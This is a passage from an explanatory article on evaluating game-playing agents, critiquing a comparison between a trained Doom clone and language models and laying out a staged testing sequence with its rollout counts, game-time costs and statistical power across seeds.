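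Agents may also be compared under unequal conditions. Golchinfar and colleagues compared their Doom clone with four language models that received the same text version of the screen. The clone had trained on this arena and display and took 31 milliseconds per decision, while the language models had no such training and took between 0.6 and 13 seconds. The paper compares the clone's 178 kills with 13 for all the language models together, but one of those models played only three episodes and another only five. Per episode, the clone made 17.8 kills and the best language model made 0.8. The clone was clearly better at this test, but the result doesn't show how much of its lead came from training, speed or design.

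A fair comparison gives every agent the same observations, actions and timing, or adds controls that change one of these at a time. Shin and colleagues' waiting teacher controls for speed. They also had the teacher decide from the text description that the clone receives and found no measurable loss of accuracy, so the simplified input probably doesn't explain the clone's weaker play.

### A testing sequence and its cost

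Suppose a developer wants to compare two training methods, with five seeds each:

1. **Find broken runs with the loss.** Calculate validation loss for all ten runs, using the image-processing code from live play, and investigate any run that is far from the others. This takes minutes and no play.
2. **Choose with short rollouts.** Take four checkpoints from each run and play each one for 20 one-minute rollouts on validation levels. Keep the best checkpoint from every run, not just from the best run. This takes 800 rollouts, or about 13 hours of game time. Testing two action rules doubles it.
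3. **Report on fresh levels.** Fix every setting, then play each of the ten chosen policies for 80 two-minute rollouts on levels that nobody has used before, with the same starts for all. Report failures to start separately. This takes another 800 rollouts, or about 27 hours.

The total is 40 hours of game time, or five hours if eight copies of the game run at once and the extra load doesn't disturb the timing. Having a person rate all the final rollouts would add 27 hours of watching.

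The last step gives 400 rollouts per method, enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one if the seeds hardly differ. If the true success rate varies between seeds by 10 points, the standard error of the difference between methods is about 7 points, and training more seeds would help more than running more rollouts per seed.

The developer of the new Doom clone followed a similar sequence when improving it with reinforcement learning. He or she judged each checkpoint on 40 episodes and took the final score from 1,000 episodes on other seeds. Each round of training, selection and testing took less than two hours on a laptop.
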